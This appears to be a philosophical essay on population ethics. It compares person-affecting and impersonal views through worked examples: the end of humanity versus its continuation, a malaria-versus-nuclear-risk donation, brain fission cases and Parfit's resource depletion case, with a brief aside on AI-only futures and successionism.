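# Person-Affecting Views and Preferences over Whole Worlds in Judging the Far Future

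## Person-affecting views, impersonal views and preferences over worlds

Population ethics is the branch of moral philosophy that deals with choices affecting who will exist and how many people there will be. A couple thinking about another child and a government setting climate policy both face such choices. One long-running dispute is about what can make one outcome better than another. On a *person-affecting view*, an outcome is better or worse only, or mainly, because it is better or worse for particular people. On an *impersonal view*, an outcome can be better even if it is better for no particular person.

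The two can disagree about a simple pair of outcomes. In Last Generation, the eight billion people now alive all live well and have no more children, and humanity ends when the last of them dies. In Continuation, the same eight billion live slightly less well but have children, and humanity goes on for a very long time. Suppose each person now alive has a lifetime well-being of 100 in Last Generation and 95 in Continuation, everyone born later also has 95, and a life below zero is not worth living. Everyone alive today is then better off in Last Generation, and later generations are not worse off in it, because they never exist. Compared person by person, Continuation is worse for eight billion people and apparently better for no one. Yet someone comparing the two histories as wholes may think Continuation is obviously the one to choose, since it contains vastly more good life.

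Derek Parfit (2017), in *Future People, the Non-Identity Problem, and Person-Affecting Principles*, discusses a case similar to this pair. People discover how to live for a thousand years, but doing so would leave them unable to have children. Everyone chooses the longer life, and humanity ends with them. Parfit thought this would probably be very much worse than survival, given what later people could achieve over the next million or billion years, though he allowed that the opposing principles "are not obviously mistaken". It matters that the living do well in such a case, because any unhappiness they feel is a loss to particular people, which a person-affecting view can count too. In *Against Person Affecting Views* (2009), for example, most people in a world of mass sterilization are unhappy about what has happened to them. In Last Generation, the figure of 100 already includes any regret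 people feel about being the last.

Last Generation and Continuation are *worlds*, or world states, each compared as a whole. Andreas Mogensen (2023), in *Philosophical Considerations Relevant to Valuing Continued Human Survival*, describes a possible world, "very roughly", as a complete history of everything. Anyone ranking Last Generation therefore has to judge both the good lives in it and the emptiness that follows them.

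### Forms of the person-affecting view

On the *strong person-affecting view*, one world is better than another only if it is better for someone. Parfit's version is that an outcome cannot be worse if it would be worse for no one. Last Generation is worse for no one, so it is not worse than Continuation. If we add the mild premise that an outcome is better when it is better for some people and worse for nobody, then Last Generation is better than Continuation.

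The *necessitarian view* counts only the welfare of *necessary people*, those who will exist whichever option is chosen. It ignores *contingent people*, who will exist only on some options. Here the necessary people are the eight billion, and the view favors Last Generation because it gives them 100 rather than 95. But who counts as necessary depends on which options are available. Parfit's *On Doing the Best for Our Children* (1976) describes a woman who plans to become pregnant in a few months and learns that treatment now would spare the child a disability. If her only options are to take the treatment or refuse it, the same child exists either way, and refusing makes that child worse off. If she can also stay childless, the child becomes contingent, and a principle that covers only necessary people gives the disability no weight.

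*Presentism* counts only people alive at the moment of choice, and it too favours Last Generation. Unlike the necessitarian view, it leaves out people who are certain to be born but have not been born yet. Hilary Greaves points out in *Population axiology* that a presentist must call two futures equally good when one gives later people bliss and the other gives them hell, and she finds few if any serious defenders of the position. *Actualism*, which she thinks is more popular, counts everyone who does or will in fact exist, so its verdict depends on which option is chosen. The good lives of later generations count in favour of Continuation if humanity continues, but if it stops, those people never exist and Last Generation comes out ahead.

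On the *weak person-affecting view*, benefit to particular people is one dimension of value among several. Last Generation is then better in one respect, and whether it is better overall depends on the other dimensions and their weights. *The Nonidentity Problem*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, uses the word "pluralistic" for theories that recognise both person-affecting and impersonal values.

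Two narrower claims often accompany these views. *Neutrality* is the claim that adding a person with a good life, while leaving everyone else as they were, makes the world neither better nor worse. Neutrality alone does not rank Continuation against Last Generation, because Continuation also takes five points from each of the living. Someone who gives the added people no weight considers only that loss and chooses Last Generation. *The Asymmetry* is the claim that an expected bad life is a reason against creating someone, while an expected good life is no reason for it. Theron Pummer, in *Future Suffering and the Non-Identity Problem*, formulates it as the claim that morality requires us not to create miserable people but does not require us to create happy ones. Because all the later lives in Continuation are good, the Asymmetry gives no reason to prefer that world. It would give a reason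 against that world if even a small share of those lives were wretched, which seems hard to avoid over a long enough history.

The strong view's verdict depends on the assumption that nobody benefits by coming into existence, which the necessitarian and the presentist do not need. Parfit noticed in the 1976 essay that without this assumption a person-affecting principle may lead back to the view that more happy people are better. In 2017 he rejected the assumption, arguing that a good life is good for the person who has it even though never existing would not have been worse for that person. He called this an existential benefit. On his Wide Principle, one outcome is in one way worse than another if it benefits people less than the other would have, even if the people are different in each. Although this principle is still labelled "person-affecting", it favours Continuation if the future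 is long and good.

### Impersonal views

The best-known impersonal view is the *total view*, which ranks worlds by the sum of welfare in them. Greaves writes the value of a world as the number of people who ever live in it multiplied by their average well-being. Past people are the same in both worlds, so they don't affect the comparison. The living contribute 8 billion × 100 = 800 billion units in Last Generation and 8 billion × 95 = 760 billion in Continuation. At 95 units each, about 421 million later people would make up the 40 billion difference. That is roughly a twentieth of the present population, so the total view favours Continuation on almost any reading of "humanity goes on". One objection to the view is that it implies what Parfit named the Repugnant Conclusion, that for any world of excellent lives there is a better one, with a far larger population, in which every life is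 barely worth living.

Favouring Continuation is no part of what "impersonal" means, though. The *average view* is impersonal as well, and it ranks worlds by average well-being. Taken over people alive now or later, the average is 100 in Last Generation and 95 in Continuation, so here the average view sides with the necessitarian. (Taken over everyone who has ever lived, as a strict reading requires, the answer also depends on how well past people lived.)

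The vocabulary grew out of an exchange between Jan Narveson and Parfit. In *Utilitarianism and New Generations*, Narveson (1967) denied that unborn people are a special kind of people. He later described the paper's main point as being that utilitarianism commits one to making people happy, but not to making happy people. By 1973 this had become a slogan, which Greaves quotes: "We are in favour of making people happy, but neutral about making happy people." Parfit replied to Narveson, among others, in a 1976 essay that already contrasted "impersonal" principles with "person-affecting" ones. He treated the subject more fully in his book *Reasons and Persons*, from which *The Non-Identity Problem* (Parfit 1984) is an extract. There he called the part of morality that covers future generations the most important part of moral theory. He summarized the person-affecting idea as the thought that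 what is bad must be bad for someone, and objected that many of our choices also determine who is born. At the time he thought the remedy was an impersonal principle, a suggestion he later called "a bad mistake".

### Goodness, preference and benefit

Narveson also made a remark that has had less attention than his slogan. According to Greaves's report of his 1973 paper, he held that morality has to do with how we treat whatever people there are, and that whether one prefers there to be more or fewer of them is "a matter of taste". Such a taste is still a preference, and people can hold it very firmly.

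A childless woman of seventy might choose Continuation over Last Generation for either of two reasons. She may believe that Continuation is *impersonally good*, or at least impersonally better. This claim about the two worlds is agent-neutral in Mogensen's sense, meaning that it reflects no particular individual's perspective. If it is true, her neighbour who prefers Last Generation prefers the worse world. Alternatively, she may have a *preference over worlds*, a ranking of whole worlds that is her own and may depend on things other than anyone's welfare. She would then vote for Continuation and give up her five points for it without thinking that her neighbour has made a mistake.

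Whether she benefits from having her preference satisfied is a separate question. She will be dead for nearly all of the history she cares about. If welfare includes getting what one wants, she may be better off because humanity continues, even though she never learns of it. If only experiences count, the continuation itself does not benefit her, although the comfort of expecting it might. Any such benefit would go to a particular living person, so a necessitarian or a presentist would have to count it. With enough people like her, the living might not be worse off in Continuation. The figures of 100 and 95 exclude that possibility by stipulation, since they are lifetime totals that already include every benefit.

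She can reject the claim of impersonal goodness and keep the preference. The strong person-affecting view implies that Continuation is not the better world, but it is not about what people should want. A person can think that no language is better than any other and still want her own to survive. By rejecting the claim, though, she loses a ground for saying that other people ought to share her ranking. Her preference may also conflict with her own morality, because everyone else would lose five points if she brought Continuation about, and that loss counts in full on a person-affecting view. Conversely, the neighbour may grant that Continuation is the better world and still want Last Generation for the sake of his five points.

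### Utility as a record of a ranking

Economists and decision theorists represent preferences with a *utility function*, a name that can confuse readers because "utility" has two senses. In *Utility*, John Broome (1991) quotes Jeremy Bentham's older sense, in which utility is a tendency to produce benefit, pleasure or happiness. *Lessons from economics* gives the usual sense in economic theory, in which one thing has greater utility than another if and only if the person prefers it. This definition does not imply that utility is the person's good. *Welfare Economics and Interpersonal Utility Comparisons* dates the spread of this usage to the years after the 1930s, when economists took up the ordinal sense of utility, in which the numbers represent only an ordering.

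A utility function over worlds therefore uses numbers to represent a ranking of worlds. If we add a third world, Early End, in which everyone dies this year, the woman might rank Continuation first, Last Generation second and Early End last. The numbers 3, 2 and 1 would represent this ranking, and so would 1,000, 2 and −50. Neither set measures her happiness or that of anyone in those worlds.

Her attitude to risk narrows the choice of numbers further. Suppose she is indifferent between Last Generation for certain and a gamble that gives a 90 per cent chance of Continuation and a 10 per cent chance of Early End. Under a method due to John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, if Early End gets 0 and Continuation gets 1, Last Generation gets 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0 = 0.9. The zero and the size of the unit remain arbitrary. Doubling each number and adding ten gives 10, 11.8 and 12, which represent the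 same preferences among gambles. The gaps between the numbers reflect the risks she would run to get one world rather than another. They may also reflect things other than welfare, such as whether her language survives. The total view can also assign a number to each world, but its numbers are sums of welfare and may rank the worlds differently than she does.

### Welfare subjects and populated worlds

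A *welfare subject* is a being for whom things can go well or badly. Philosophers disagree about which beings qualify, and also about which have moral status, a related notion for which Mogensen sets out the main candidate criteria. Many philosophers require sentience, a capacity for experiences that feel good or bad. Some think consciousness is enough, even without such feelings, and others think a being that isn't conscious could qualify by having preferences. A minority extends moral status to organisms with no mental life. Mogensen also notes that on some views an ecosystem could matter in its own right without having interests, so a thing may have moral status without being a welfare subject.

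"A populated world" can thus mean a world that contains humans or one that contains welfare subjects. Human extinction need not eliminate all welfare subjects. Mogensen observes that an engineered pandemic would be unlikely to threaten animals distantly related to humans. The philosopher Peter Singer seems to switch from one sense to the other in a *New York Times* essay quoted by ARPA Canada, a Reformed Christian political group. He imagines that everyone agrees to sterilization, so that humanity could "party our way into extinction", and remarks that this makes no one worse off. He then adds that it would be wrong to choose "the non-sentient universe". But sentient animals such as pigs and crows would still exist after humans died out in this way.

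The word "human" is also vague. Mogensen imagines a future with no human organisms but billions of emulated minds, which run on computers and derive from scans of members of *Homo sapiens*. Their psychologies and virtual bodies are much like ours, and he suggests they may be human in some meaningful sense.

In an *AI-only future*, AI systems continue and humans do not. Whether such a future contains welfare subjects depends on what the systems are like. If they are not welfare subjects, then on the total view, animals aside, everything that happens after the last human death has zero value. If they are, and their lives are good, that future may be better than a human one on the total view. Someone who prefers a world with humans in it can rank both kinds of AI-only future below Continuation. So *successionism*, the position that it would be acceptable or good for AI systems to take humanity's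 place, is a different proposal depending on which kind of AI system its defender has in mind.

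## Saving a life now or making future lives possible

Elliott Thornley's *A Fission Problem for Person-Affecting Views* (2024) opens with a choice between two donations of $4,500. The donor is confident that a donation to the Against Malaria Foundation would save a child, who would then live another 70 good years. The donor estimates that a donation to the Nuclear Threat Initiative, which works to prevent nuclear and other catastrophes, would raise the probability that humanity survives the coming century by one in ten quadrillion, or 10⁻¹⁶. If humanity survives, the donor expects the future to contain 10¹⁷ good lives of about 70 years each.

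A quick argument favours the nuclear donation:

1. The malaria donation adds about 70 years of good life.
2. The nuclear donation adds about 700 years in expectation, that is, when we multiply the possible gain by its probability: 10⁻¹⁶ × 10¹⁷ = 10 lives, and 10 × 70 = 700 years.
3. It is better to add 700 years of good life than 70.
4. So the money should go to the Nuclear Threat Initiative.

The argument also assumes that we should compare risky options by their expected results and that we should do whatever is best. Someone who thinks a chance of 10⁻¹⁶ is too small to act on can reject the argument on those grounds, without taking a view about who benefits. But Thornley thinks the most natural response is a person-affecting objection to step 3. The 70 years would go to a child who exists regardless of the donation, while nearly all of the 700 years would go to people who might never exist.

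For a necessitarian, the gap between the donations is enormous. Suppose a catastrophe would shorten the lives of the eight billion people now alive by 40 years each. A 10⁻¹⁶ chance of preventing it would give them an expected total of about 17 minutes of life, compared with 70 years from the other donation.

Other person-affecting views are less strict. On what Thornley calls a *hard* view, creating good lives can never justify leaving other people worse off, which favors the malaria donation. On a *soft* view, it can if the new lives are good enough, so the donor may choose either charity but is never required to choose the nuclear one. How to extend such views to choices involving risk is still an open question.

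### Why the reply persuades

In *Common-sense cases where "hypothetical future people" matter* (2022), the forum writer tlevin recalls a student who said he cared about children going hungry today, not about hypothetical future people. Tlevin disagreed but found the objection moving. If a child dies for want of a bed net, that particular child has lost 70 years of life and had a complaint against anyone who could easily have helped. If humanity ends, none of the 10¹⁷ possible people has lost anything, because they never exist.

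Like the strong view's verdict on Last Generation, this reasoning assumes that nobody benefits by coming into existence. That assumption is hard to deny. If existing is better for someone, it seems that not existing would have been worse for her, but then there would have been nobody for it to be worse for. Parfit's existential benefits were one attempt to solve this problem. Carlsmith (2021), in *Making happy people is good. Just ask the golden rule*, goes further and reports that he lacks the intuition of neutrality altogether. He thinks that creating someone with a wonderful life does something very significant for that person.

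Ordinary judgments about having children seem to support the person-affecting side. Broome describes a couple who know that their child would have a good life, but who choose not to have one because they expect to be better off childless. Few people think they act wrongly. He adds that most of us think the couple had no reason to have the child in the first place, rather than a reason that was outweighed by their own good.

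Chappell (2016), in *Rethinking the Asymmetry*, disputes that last step. He points out that we aren't required to give all we can to the global poor, yet nobody concludes that helping them does no good. The demands of pregnancy and child-rearing could by themselves explain why there is no duty to procreate. To test this explanation, he removes those demands in a case called Distant Realm, where a colony of flourishing people will pop into existence in some inaccessible place unless you pluck and eat a particular apple. He thinks you clearly have good reason to leave the apple alone, and that eating it would plausibly be wrong.

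The case isolates the question well, but it won't persuade everyone. Center for Reducing Suffering's *Reply to Chappell's Rethinking the Asymmetry* suggests that even if such lives contain positive value, it may not outweigh the worst things in them, such as their most intense suffering. That reply depends on a particular view about suffering. Someone who thinks the colonists' lives are good on balance but still sees no reason to spare the apple must rely on neutrality itself.

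Many people also feel that possible people should not compete with actual ones. Suppose we can either greatly improve the life of Ann, who exists and is doing badly, or create Ben, whose life would contain as much good as we could give Ann. Most people would help Ann. Chappell agrees, but he thinks much of the reason may be that she is so badly off. If we replace her with Annabelle, who already has an excellent life, he finds the answer less clear. A child who dies young of malaria is also badly off, having had very little. A donor could therefore prefer the malaria charity because it helps the badly off, and that preference does not support ignoring possible people.

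### Narveson's argument

In 1967, Narveson defended utilitarianism against the common objection that it obliges us to have as many children as possible so long as their happiness exceeds their misery. He set aside indirect effects, such as the pleasure a child gives her parents, and asked only whether the child's own happiness could be a reason to have her.

Narveson takes the utilitarian principle to be that everyone should be as happy as possible, which he reads to mean that if a person exists, that person should be as happy as possible. On this reading, every duty arises from effects on someone, so we must always be able to say whose happiness is in question. If a couple had a child twice as happy as the average, the average would go up, but Narveson thinks it is a fallacy to conclude that the general happiness has increased. He imagines a king who tells the people of Fervia that their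 happiness is about to rise greatly, because a city of very happy Martians will soon become part of the country. The Fervians have no reason to be impressed, because the king has changed the group over which he takes the average, and none of them is any happier.

The child herself may be happy, but Narveson denies that being born can make her *happier*, because she has no earlier or alternative state to compare with this one. So nobody's happiness has increased, and as far as direct effects go, there is no moral reason to have her.

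He treats a miserable child differently, on logical grounds. We break a duty to relieve suffering only if someone suffers whom we have failed to help. Having a child who is bound to suffer creates such a person, but if we decline to have a happy child, there is no one whom we have failed to make happy. He compares this to promising. We ought to keep the promises we make, but it does not follow that we ought to make as many as possible.

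The philosopher J. J. C. Smart said that he could not help preferring a universe of two million happy beings to one of a million equally happy beings. Narveson considered this preference a matter of taste, and so "morally irrelevant". He held the same view, on utilitarian grounds, of preferring a universe with people to one without.

If his reading of the principle is right, the conclusion follows, because apart from those 17 minutes the nuclear donation would not increase anyone's happiness. But a total utilitarian starts from a different principle, that there should be as much happiness as possible, and we can fall short of that without neglecting anyone. The analogy with promises doesn't settle which principle to accept, because it fits only if happiness matters solely for the sake of people who exist anyway. So the argument shows that a duty to make people happy does not include a duty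 to create happy people, but it leaves open whether we have some other reason to create them. *Making People Happy, Not Making Happy People* (Frick 2014) defends at length the view that we have no reason to create people just because their lives would be worth living.

Narveson later softened his position. By the time of *Population and Having Children Now*, he had abandoned utilitarianism. He answered "of course!" when asked whether the prospect of a child's happy life is a good reason to have the child. He still denied that birth confers anything on the child, or that anyone has a duty to have children for this reason. A donor who accepted this later view could see something good in the nuclear donation without feeling obliged to make it.

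### When the population is fixed

None of this seems to matter in most everyday decisions. Suppose a village with three residents can pay for a clinic or a bus service, or keep its money. The table gives each person's lifetime welfare. The last two columns are not needed yet.

| Option | Asha | Bruno | Carla | Sum for these three | Dev | Sum for all four |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Clinic | 80 | 60 | 70 | 210 | never exists | 210 |
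| Bus | 60 | 75 | 65 | 200 | 50 | 250 |
| Neither | 60 | 60 | 60 | 180 | never exists | 180 |

Asha, Bruno and Carla exist whichever option the village chooses, so a necessitarian who adds up welfare and a total utilitarian count the same people's welfare. Both rank the clinic first, the bus second and keeping the money last. They may not notice that they disagree about population ethics when they debate policies such as vaccines or school meals.

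Now suppose that Dev's parents would meet on the bus, so he exists only if the village chooses it, and that his life would be worth 50. The necessitarian leaves him out and still favours the clinic by 210 to 200. The total utilitarian includes him and favours the bus by 250 to 210. They disagree because Dev's life is worth more than the clinic's lead of 10 among the necessary people. If it were worth only 8, both would choose the clinic. The donation is an extreme version of the same choice. One option gives a necessary person 70 years, and the other gives necessary people almost nothing and contingent people 700 years.

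The agreement also depends on adding up welfare. Nebel (2019), in *A fixed-population problem for the person-affecting restriction*, argues that if some levels of welfare are incommensurable, the strong person-affecting view conflicts with minimal requirements of impartial beneficence even when the same people exist whichever option is chosen.

Real near-term choices are also less simple than the village's choice before Dev. Broome (2005), in *Should We Value Population?*, gives the example of safer roads. Many of the people they save go on to have children, and the combined well-being of all their descendants will generally exceed that of the people originally saved. Yet economists who put a value on road safety routinely leave the descendants out, and Broome did not know of one who had included them. He sees this as a sign of how deeply neutrality is embedded in our thinking, although he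 ends by rejecting neutrality as a claim about goodness. Some of the apparent agreement over near-term choices therefore comes from leaving descendants out of the calculation.

This point affects step 1 of the quick argument, because the child saved from malaria may also have children. Broome sees no demographic mechanism that would return the population to its earlier path after such a change. If the child's survival adds one extra person in each generation, then by the tenth generation, counting the child as the first, the malaria donation has also added 700 years. This may overstate the effect, since limits on resources could eventually cancel it. But anyone who counts contingent people for the nuclear charity must also count them for the malaria charity, so the nuclear charity's ten-to-one advantage may not hold.

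*Person-affecting views may be dominated* (2019) notes that almost any action soon changes which children are conceived, through long chains of small effects. Hardly anyone beyond those already alive is therefore a necessary person, someone who will exist whichever option we choose. The essay reports that the philosopher Michael Plant concluded from a view of this kind that altruists should concentrate on short-run effects on long-lived creatures, which include humans and dogs but not chickens or ants.

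### Anna divides

Thornley's main argument against person-affecting views uses an imaginary operation that he adapts from Parfit. Surgeons can split Anna's brain and put each half into an exact replica of her body. The two resulting people, Lefty and Righty, both have all her psychological features, and her stream of consciousness flows without a break into each of theirs. If nobody operates, Anna lives a life worth 80 and dies. Thornley compares this with several ways of dividing her:

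| Option | Anna | Lefty | Righty |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| No Split | 80 | never exists | never exists |
| Split A | 70 | 100 | 100 |
| Split B | 10 | 90 | 10 |
| Split C | 10 | 60 | 60 |

It is unclear whether to treat Lefty and Righty as contingent people. If we do, only Anna's own figures matter, and a hard view requires us to choose No Split over Split A, because 80 is more than 70. But this choice seems bad for Anna. If only Lefty survived the operation, Anna would have everything that could matter in survival, followed by a stretch of life worth 100. As Parfit's question "How could a double success be a failure?" suggests, it is hard to see how Righty also surviving could turn this into a loss.

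Treating only one of Lefty and Righty as contingent seems arbitrary, since the two halves of the brain may be exactly alike. A compromise is to count each at half weight. Split A then scores 70 + 50 + 50 = 170 and beats No Split, as it should. But Split C scores 10 + 30 + 30 = 70 and loses to No Split. Thornley argues that Split C is in fact better for Anna than No Split. Split B is better for her than No Split, because with Lefty alone she would have 10 and then 90, and adding Righty's good life does not make that outcome worse for her. Split C is better for her than Split B, because Lefty loses 30, Righty gains 50, and the two end up equal. So on this first horn of the dilemma, a supposedly person-affecting view implies that we should choose an option that is worse for the only person who exists either way.

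The alternative is to count Lefty and Righty fully, as we would count Anna. This gives sensible verdicts on all four options but brings back the problems of the total view in a new form. If we could divide everyone now alive into enough people with lives barely worth living, this approach would favour doing so because it would increase total welfare. Thornley finds this about as repugnant as Parfit's original conclusion. We might also have to divide one happy person instead of relieving another person's suffering.

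Thornley draws a parallel for sacrifice too. Expected total utilitarianism implies that eight billion people should give up nearly everything good in their lives for quite a small increase in the chance of a future with 10¹⁷ wonderful lives. The threshold is an increase of about eight in a hundred million (8 × 10⁹ divided by 10¹⁷). Thornley gives eight in ten million, which appears to be a slip, but his argument doesn't depend on the exact figure. If humans reproduced like amoebae, so that each person in that future continued someone alive today, then a person-affecting view that counted the products of division fully, and otherwise followed the total utilitarian's rules, would imply that people should make the same sacrifice.

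A defender could blame those other rules, such as adding up welfare or multiplying by probabilities. Thornley agrees that changing them would help, but an impersonal view could adopt the same changes and benefit equally. A better reply is that the new cases are less troubling. In the amoeba world, the people who make the sacrifice are the ones who stand to enjoy the future, so the sacrifice resembles saving for old age. Thornley admits that he has no further argument against this reply, and says only that the thought of enjoying the payoff himself gives him little comfort when the sacrifice is so great and the payoff so unlikely. He has a firmer answer about suffering, because dividing a happy person does nothing for someone else who is in pain.

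How serious the dilemma is for someone with a person-affecting view probably depends on why they adopted it. Someone who adopted it to escape the odd results of the total view will face very similar results. Someone who adopted it because never existing deprives nobody is in a better position. Refusing to divide Anna does deprive her of something, so this person can count Lefty and Righty fully and still regard the 10¹⁷ strangers as contingent. The person-affecting reply to the quick argument then still stands, although its defender has to accept some strange conclusions about fission. Thornley's wider case also includes objections unrelated to division, and other critics claim that neutrality can lead a person to make a cycle of trades that leaves them worse off.

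### Giving possible people some weight

Chappell proposes a middle position between counting possible people fully and ignoring them. We would give greater weight to the interests of people who exist, or will exist, regardless of what we now decide, and partial weight to the interests of everyone else. On this view, we have strong reasons to help existing people and weaker reasons to create good lives. This fits both the judgment that Ann comes before Ben and the judgment about the apple.

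Which donation is better now depends on *w*, the weight of a year of good life for a contingent person, compared with 1 for a year of an existing person's life. On Thornley's original figures, the malaria donation is worth 70 and the nuclear donation is worth 700*w*, so the nuclear donation is better if *w* is more than one tenth. For example, it is worth 350 if *w* is one half, but only 35 if *w* is one twentieth.

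Preferring Ann to Ben when the benefits are equal shows only that *w* is less than 1. To estimate *w*, we could ask how much larger Ben's benefit would have to be before we would create him instead. A donor who says three times as large should choose the nuclear charity, and one who says twenty times should choose the malaria charity. Many people would struggle to give any figure, and a probability estimate such as 10⁻¹⁶ is at least as uncertain. If the true probability is ten times higher, the two donations tie at a weight of one hundredth, and if it is ten times lower, they tie even for someone who counts everyone equally.

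A fixed weight also protects existing people only to a limited extent. With *w* at one thousandth, the nuclear donation is better if it adds more than 70,000 expected years, which requires a probability of just over 10⁻¹⁴. At any positive weight, a large enough future outweighs saving a life now. One could cap the total value of contingent lives, but once the cap is reached, creating another colony of flourishing people would not be worth giving up an apple.

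Bad lives need separate treatment. Suppose we can either spare Ann a modest harm or prevent the birth of Moe, who would be miserable. If we discount Moe's interests because he is contingent, we may let him be born, and he will then be an actual person whose misery counts in full. Chappell suggests discounting only a possible person's interest in coming into existence, and giving full weight to the interest in not being created. This can change which charity gets the donation. At a weight of one fifth, the nuclear charity comes out ahead by 140 to 70 if all the future lives are good. If a tenth of them are as bad as the rest are good, the good years count for 126 and the bad ones for minus 70. The total of 56 is less than the malaria charity's 70, so the money goes to the malaria charity.

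## Conserving or depleting resources when the choice decides who is born

The choice between charities could greatly affect how many people will exist. Person-affecting views face a different difficulty when a choice changes who will exist but not how many. Parfit imagined a community deciding whether to deplete or conserve certain resources. Depletion would make life slightly better for the next two centuries. For many centuries after that, life would be much worse than under Conservation, because people would have to find substitutes for the depleted resources.

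The table gives invented welfare figures for a simplified version with one present generation and one later generation. Groups C and D each contain ten billion people, and nobody belongs to both.

| Policy | People alive now (8 billion) | Group C (10 billion) | Group D (10 billion) |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Conservation | 50 | 100 | never exist |
| Depletion | 52 | never exist | 50 |

All these lives are worth living. On the total view, Conservation is far better, with 400 + 1,000 = 1,400 billion units of welfare against 416 + 500 = 916 billion.

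### Why the later people would be different people

Each of us grew from a particular egg and sperm. Parfit claimed only that if someone's parents had not conceived them within a month of when they did, that person would in fact never have existed. A policy on resources affects where people work, whom they meet and when they have children. Parfit asked how many of us would have been born if nobody had invented railways and motor cars.

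The effect compounds over generations, because a person can exist under both policies only if both parents do. Suppose, for illustration, that couples form at random and that a child whose parents exist under both policies has a one-in-two chance of existing under both too. Half the children of people now alive would then be the same under either policy. A grandchild would need two parents from that half and would then have the same one-in-two chance, so the share falls to ½ × ½ × ½, or one in eight. It drops below 1 per cent in the third generation, and by the fifth only about five people in ten billion would exist under both policies. Parfit thought it plausible that after one or two centuries there would be none.

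Everyone alive today gets 52 under Depletion instead of 50. Members of Group D get 50, and a life worth living is not worse for someone than never existing. Members of Group C would have had 100, but they never exist if the community chooses Depletion, so they lose nothing. Depletion is therefore better for eight billion people and worse for no one. On the strong person-affecting view it cannot be the worse outcome, and a necessitarian will favour it because it gives the people alive today a total of 416 billion rather than 400 billion.

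Most people who consider the case still think Depletion is worse. Parfit used the term *non-identity problem* for the need to explain why. He thought the objection to Depletion was as strong as it would be if the same people lived under both policies, a position he called the No-Difference View. His evidence that others agreed came from people he knew. In 2017 he acknowledged that many who had thought about the problem believed the objection was real but weaker.

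### Accepting the result

A few philosophers accept that there is nothing wrong with choosing Depletion. According to Parfit, David Boonin grants that such a policy can make things go much worse but denies that choosing it is wrong, since it is worse for nobody. Boonin compares it with declining to give a small sum that would save a distant child. Most of us think that giving would be better but that keeping the money is not wrong.

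Boonin admits that some cases are harder to accept. A society might choose a cheap energy policy that slightly raises its standard of living but causes toxic waste to leak 500 years later, killing tens of thousands of people. His principle implies that this choice is not wrong if the victims have lives worth living and would never have existed under a safer policy.

Parfit replied that the comparison with charity depends on how much we would have to sacrifice to do the better act. Suppose we change the table so that people alive now get 50 under either policy. Conserving then requires no sacrifice, yet someone who thinks an act cannot be wrong if it is worse for no one must still permit Depletion. This version of the case seems to me the most damaging to Boonin, because he can no longer rely on the comparison with charity.

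Boonin also argues that we resist his conclusion because low welfare usually means that someone has made another person worse off, and we carry this association over to unusual cases where it does not hold. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that philosophers who keep the difference between the two clearly in mind still condemn Depletion. That counts against Boonin's explanation, although a habit of judgment can persist after we have noticed it.

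### Giving particular people extra weight

On the weak person-affecting view, the gain to people now alive counts in favour of Depletion, but the much lower quality of later lives can count against it. We can discount contingent people's welfare by multiplying it by *w*, the weight from the choice between charities. The living gain 16 billion units from Depletion, while the later population has 500 billion fewer. Conservation is better if 500*w* is more than 16, which means *w* must be above 3.2 per cent, so someone can discount contingent people very heavily and still reject Depletion.

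Giving extra weight to particular people means giving up the No-Difference View. Parfit tested that view with two medical programmes, each of which would prevent a disability in 1,000 children a year. Pregnancy Testing would detect a condition that doctors can treat before birth, so the same children would be born healthy. Preconception Testing would detect a condition that disappears within two months, so the women would wait and have different, healthy children. There is money for only one programme. A weak view that gives this extra weight favours Pregnancy Testing, because only that programme makes anyone better off than they would otherwise have been.

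Parfit judged the programmes equally worthwhile. Whichever one we cancel, 1,000 children a year will have the disability. The children whom doctors could have cured are no worse off than the children who owe their existence to the cancellation, provided that nobody knows about the missed cure. Parfit knew some people who disagreed, and a defender of the weak view can reasonably join them, since preferring to cure someone is less strange than seeing no objection to Depletion.

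There is a more serious problem when the same person can be necessary in one comparison and contingent in another. Parfit gave this example, in which the figures are years of life:

| Outcome | Tom | Dick | Harry |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| A | 60 | 80 | never exists |
| B | 80 | never exists | 60 |
| C | never exists | 60 | 80 |

Tom exists in both A and B, and he lives 20 years longer in B. Dick's life in A is also 20 years longer than Harry's in B, but that difference counts for less because each of them exists in only one of the two outcomes. So B is better than A. By the same reasoning, C is better than B because Harry lives 20 years longer in C, and A is better than C because Dick lives 20 years longer in A. The ranking is circular, although every outcome contains one life of 60 years and one of 80.

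Larry Temkin suggested that B might be better than A when only those two are possible, and all three equally good when C is also possible. Parfit objected that the goodness of an outcome cannot depend on which other outcomes we could bring about, though he allowed that the rightness of an act might. Someone who wants to keep the extra weight could therefore use it to decide what to do but not to rank worlds.

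### Counting existence as a benefit

Parfit's own solution in 2017 was the Wide Principle, which counts existential benefits. Depletion gives each later person a benefit of 50, whereas Conservation would have given different people a benefit of 100 each. On this principle, Depletion is worse because it is *less good for* people, even though it is not *worse for* any of them. The strong view and other *narrow* principles compare only how the same person fares in different outcomes, so they do not count this difference.

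Parfit defended existential benefits by imagining that someone causes Sam to exist and suffer for fifty years. This would be bad for Sam, even though never existing would not have been better for him, since there would have been no Sam. If a terrible life can be bad for someone without such a comparison, a happy life can be good for someone without one. Anyone who accepts this can no longer defend the Asymmetry by claiming that existence can harm people but never benefit them. They could still think that reasons against harming people are stronger than reasons to benefit them.

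If we just add up everyone's benefits, the Wide Principle leads to the Repugnant Conclusion, as the total view does. Parfit therefore considered both the total benefit and the benefit to each person. He compared a million people at level 1,000 with a hundred billion at level 1. The larger population has a hundred times as much welfare in total, but each person in it has a thousandth as much, and he thought the difference per person mattered more. He offered no general way of weighing the two, and he conceded that other arguments might still lead to the Repugnant Conclusion.

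We can compare Groups C and D without treating existence as a benefit. In *Person-Affecting Views and Saturating Counterpart Relations*, Meacham proposes a person-affecting account that he says solves the non-identity problem and avoids the Repugnant Conclusion. Views of this type match people in the smaller population with people in the larger one and compare welfare within each pair (Greaves and MacAskill 2021, *The Case for Strong Longtermism*). If we match every member of Group D with a member of Group C, each pair shows a loss of 50.

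But the two people in a pair are different people, and neither suffers the loss. Anyone who objected to impersonal views because they count losses that nobody bears may find this no better. Thornley, in *A Non-Identity Dilemma for Person-Affecting Views*, argues more generally that narrow and wide views both face problems, each in a different non-identity case.

### Rights and wronging without harming

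We can wrong people without making them worse off. In James Woodward's example, an airline agent refuses to sell Smith a ticket because of his race, and the plane crashes, killing everyone on board. The refusal saves Smith's life but still violates his rights. Perhaps Depletion similarly wrongs Group D by bringing them into a world with fewer opportunities than earlier generations had.

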